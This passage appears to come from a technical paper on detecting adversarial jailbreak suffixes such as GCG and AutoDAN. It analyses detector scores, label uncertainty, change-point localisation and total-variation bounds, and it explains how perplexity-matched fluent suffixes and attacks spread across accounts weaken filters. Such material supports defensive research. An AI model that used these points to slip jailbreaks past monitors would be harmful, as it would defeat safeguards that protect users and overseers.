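| Llama 2 chat 7B | 1.00 | 0.9967 | 0.9958 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 1.00 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 |

The whole improvement comes with the change from GPT-2 to Llama 2.

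The Llama 2 models have almost no room to improve, even at the token level. Their scores are consistent with a total of 2,140 suffix tokens, 20 for each attack. If that total is right, the cost-minimising version makes 7, 5, 7 and 3 token errors with the four models, in the order of the table. A model that averages five errors could make from one to ten on a given test set by chance, so the ranking of the four means little.

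Tokenisers may explain part of the gap between the two families. GCG builds a suffix from the tokens of the model it attacks, and a count of exactly 20 tokens per suffix suggests that Hu and colleagues attacked a model with Llama 2's tokeniser. GPT-2's tokeniser splits the same text differently. The closest recall figures for the GPT-2 models differ by about 0.0003. One token in roughly 3,000 would make that difference, which implies about 28 tokens per suffix. If so, these models miss about one token per suffix. GPT-2's tokeniser may split the first or last token of a suffix into pieces, and the detector may miss the pieces that are easy to predict.

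The choice of data can also bring a detector of fluent suffixes close to a perfect score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared their change-point detector with SPD, the trained classifier from *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. On their own pool, the change-point detector had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD 0.78. Both scored higher on the attack data that SPD's developers released, at 0.98 and 0.90, and these gains were larger than the gap between the detectors on either dataset.

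A benchmark builder can learn more from an easy test by making it harder in steps. For GCG, this could mean cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 and then to 5, and recording the length at which each detector begins to fail.

### How uncertain labels limit IoU

Suppose a suffix of $\ell$ tokens ends the prompt and a detector marks exactly those tokens, but the label puts the onset $d$ tokens away from the true one. If the label starts late, it covers only $\ell-d$ of the $\ell$ marked tokens. If it starts early, it covers $d$ tokens that the detector rightly left alone. The IoU of this perfect detector is then

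$$\text{IoU}_{\text{late}} = \frac{\ell-d}{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{early}} = \frac{\ell}{\ell+d}$$

For a 20-token suffix and an error of one token, both come to about 0.95. A detector that repeated the label's mistake would score 1. If nobody knows the onset to within a token, then, a difference between two IoUs above 0.95 is no evidence that one detector is better. The limit eases as suffixes get longer:

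| Suffix length | Highest IoU, label one token late | Highest IoU, label five tokens late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When ordinary text follows the suffix, the point where the suffix ends is uncertain too. With one token in doubt at each end, the limit for a 20-token suffix falls to 0.90.

These figures apply to single prompts. If one label in ten is a token late, the best possible mean IoU over many 20-token suffixes is 0.995. The Llama 2 models could therefore exceed 0.95 only because their masks match the labels on where nearly every suffix starts. The cost-minimising version made at most seven token errors in total, so at least 100 of its 107 masks match the labels exactly.

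Agreement of this kind depends partly on whether the benchmark counts a token that spans the end of the request and the start of the suffix as request or suffix. A detector that follows the other convention loses up to 0.05 IoU on each affected 20-token suffix, even if it is just as good at finding the suffix. A benchmark builder can measure the effect by labelling the prompts under both rules and computing the IoU between the two sets of labels.

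Recording where the suffix starts when the prompt is made removes doubt about the label, but it doesn't help the detector. A fluent suffix may open with words that could just as well have ended the request, and then the text contains little evidence of where the suffix starts.

### Why a longer suffix is easier to detect but no easier to locate

A longer suffix is easier to detect because weak evidence from each token adds up. If suffix tokens score on average $\Delta$ standard deviations higher than request tokens on a measure such as surprisal, the signal-to-noise ratio over a suffix of $\ell$ tokens is $\Delta\sqrt{\ell}$. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and independent, normally distributed scores, the total score distinguishes 20 suffix tokens from 20 request tokens with an AUROC of 0.94.

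Locating the start of the suffix means choosing between candidate positions. If two candidates are $d$ tokens apart, only the $d$ tokens between them help distinguish the two, because both candidates assign all earlier tokens to the request and all later tokens to the suffix. The signal-to-noise ratio of those $d$ tokens is $\Delta\sqrt{d}$, so the difference becomes clear only when $d$ is several times $1/\Delta^2$. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the suffix, because extra tokens at the end make it more certain that there is a suffix but contain almost no information about where it began.

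Statisticians have proved this for idealised data. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) shows that a change of size $\Delta$, once large enough to detect, can be located to within an error of order $1/\Delta^2$, and that much larger errors are exponentially unlikely. *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) reaches the same rate up to a factor of $\log n$ for a sequence of $n$ observations. It also shows that no method is guaranteed to locate the change if the stretches on either side are too short for the size of the shift.

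For independent normal scores with known averages before and after the change, the best-fitting onset misses the true one by about $3/\Delta^2$ tokens on average when $\Delta$ is small. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the average error is about 12 tokens, whether the suffix has 100 tokens or 1,000. That error gives an IoU of about 0.88 for a 100-token suffix and 0.94 for a 200-token one. For a 20-token suffix, an error of about that size would make most of the mask wrong, though the detector could still classify the prompt fairly reliably.

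Under the same assumptions, the chance of locating the onset exactly is 28% for a shift of one standard deviation, 64% for two and 95% for four. The Llama 2 masks match at least 93% of the labels, which would require a shift of nearly four standard deviations. A shift that large is plausible for gibberish, but if a fluent suffix raises the scores only slightly, its exact onset will be hard to find with any method that relies on those scores. These percentages are only a guide because real tokens depend on their neighbours.

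### How overlap limits every detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. For attacks and benign prompts, it is the largest difference any detection rule can achieve between the share of attacks it flags and the share of benign prompts it flags. TV is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

It follows at once that recall minus the false positive rate is at most TV. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign prompts left alone, so

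$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}}{2} \le \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

The bound comes from Le Cam's lemma, an older result in statistics. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) applied it to telling machine-written text from human writing in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They note that a detector can reach the bound by flagging every text that is more probable under the machine distribution than under the human one, although in practice nobody knows those probabilities.

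For AUROC, the corresponding bound appears in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate $x$. At each $x$, recall is at most $x + \mathrm{TV}$ and can never exceed 1, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}} (x+\mathrm{TV})\,dx + \int_{1-\mathrm{TV}}^{1} 1\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

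The result can also be checked geometrically. The part of the unit square that the curve cannot reach is a right triangle with legs of length $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so its area is $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the same expression. The derivation does not depend on who wrote the text, so it also holds for suffix attacks.

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, balanced accuracy can be at most 0.75 and AUROC at most 0.875. Recall at a 1% false positive rate can be at most 51%. Catching 90% of attacks at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

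The earlier example of a weak fluent suffix, whose tokens each score 0.3 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones, shows how the limits move with length:

| Tokens averaged | TV | Highest balanced accuracy | Bound on AUROC | Actual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays below the bound because the ROC curve touches its upper limit at only one false positive rate. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* constructs another pair of distributions for which the AUROC equals the bound, so no tighter bound on AUROC in terms of total variation distance (TV) holds in general.

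More samples from the same source also raise TV, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples. If an account sent ten independent prompts, all with 20-token suffixes like those in the table, the TV between them and ten benign prompts would be about 0.97. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* objects that samples are often correlated and that a detector may not get many. The objection is stronger for jailbreaks, because an attacker may need only one prompt and can spread several across accounts.

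For attacks that work, the TV between whole attack prompts and whole benign prompts may be close to 1, however fluent the suffixes are. A detector could run the protected model on each prompt and flag the prompt if the reply is harmful. If every attack succeeds and no benign prompt draws a harmful reply, this rule makes no mistakes, so TV is 1. The rule is slow and needs a reliable judge of replies, but it shows that a perplexity filter may score low because of what it measures, not because the prompts are similar. This argument does not extend to failed suffixes, since the model's reply may not reveal them. TV also depends on the attacks, so a fixed attack set cannot give a ceiling that holds against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

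### What perplexity matching leaves open

A detector that uses only one number from each prompt can do no better than the TV between the distributions of that number. By the data processing inequality, this TV is never higher than the TV between the distributions of the prompts themselves, because reducing a prompt to a number cannot create differences.

Perplexity matching limits detectors that use only overall perplexity. If the perplexity distributions of adversarial and benign prompts match exactly, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, and every rule based on perplexity has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. This is a stronger guarantee than an AUROC of 0.5, under which a rule that flags both very high and very low values can still beat chance.

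Perplexity discards the order of the tokens. Suppose the schematic prompt has 12 request tokens with a surprisal of 3, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a surprisal of 8. A benign prompt could contain the same 32 values in a mixed order, by repeating the pattern 8, 8, 3, 8, 8, 3, 8, 3 four times. Both prompts have a mean surprisal of 6.125, and therefore the same perplexity, and both have a maximum token surprisal of 8. A running sum that adds each surprisal minus 6.125, and resets to zero whenever it would go negative, does distinguish them. In the attack it stays at zero through the request and then climbs to 37.5, while in the benign prompt it never rises above 4.4.

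### Scores above the headline result

Alshaalan and Rodrigues got their best results on LLaMA-2-7B by applying such a sum to surprisal instead of entropy. AUROC ranks the four combinations they tried in the same order as F1:

| Signal | Scoring | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Running sum | 0.874 | 0.918 |
| Entropy (the headline detector) | Running sum | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Surprisal | Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.783 |
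| Entropy | Highest single token | 0.699 | 0.706 |

The paper's headline detector is therefore not its best one. Lowering the slack to $-0.5$ narrows the gap in F1 between the two running sums from 0.056 to 0.037, because it helps the entropy version and slightly hurts the other. The experiment covers only one model, so the two signals may rank differently on other models. It also doesn't test a sum that uses both signals, or the difference between surprisal and entropy that *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* proposed.

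These scores also give a minimum for the overlap limit. On a balanced set, a detector's recall exceeds its false positive rate by at least $3 - 2/F_1$. For an F1 of 0.874 this is 0.71, so, sampling error aside, the TV between the attacks and the benign prompts is between 0.71 and 1. Even at 0.71, the bound would allow an AUROC of 0.96, compared with the 0.918 reached so far.

Measuring total variation (TV) distance directly is impractical because there are too many possible texts. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* estimates the TV between GPT-2's output and human writing by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing short sequences of groups. The estimate was lower for larger models, which suggests that suffixes written by better language models could be harder to tell from ordinary text. But merging tokens into groups can hide differences, so even a perfect estimate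 of this kind gives only a lower bound on the true TV.

A model computes its next-token probabilities from its internal activations, so detectors that read the activations have at least as much information as detectors that read the probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports consistently high F1 scores for separating jailbreaks from benign prompts by hidden states and attention outputs, without fine-tuning the model. These scores cannot be compared directly with 0.874, because a classifier that separates jailbreaks in general may respond to a prompt's topic or source rather than to a suffix.

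Results for attacks with the same name may be based on different prompts. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) cites the method by Liu, Xu and colleagues as AutoDAN, while the matched benchmark lists that method as AutoDAN-HGA.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests its detectors on optimised suffixes that were new to them. It pairs 32 AutoDAN suffixes and 24 GCG suffixes with 50 harmful requests each. Of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts, 77% drew harmful replies, as did 74% of the 1,200 GCG prompts. An active monitor caught four times as many of the prompts as a detector that learns continuously from new data, and five times as many of those that succeeded. The monitor still did worse on these prompts than on standard jailbreaks.

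The test uses each suffix 50 times, so it has far less variety than its size suggests. If the outcomes for the same suffix had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts would be equivalent to about 63 independent ones. The researchers traced the remaining misses to the step that separates the adversarial part of a prompt from the rest. That step failed when part of the input was nonsensical, so locating the attack more accurately might also raise this monitor's prompt-level score.
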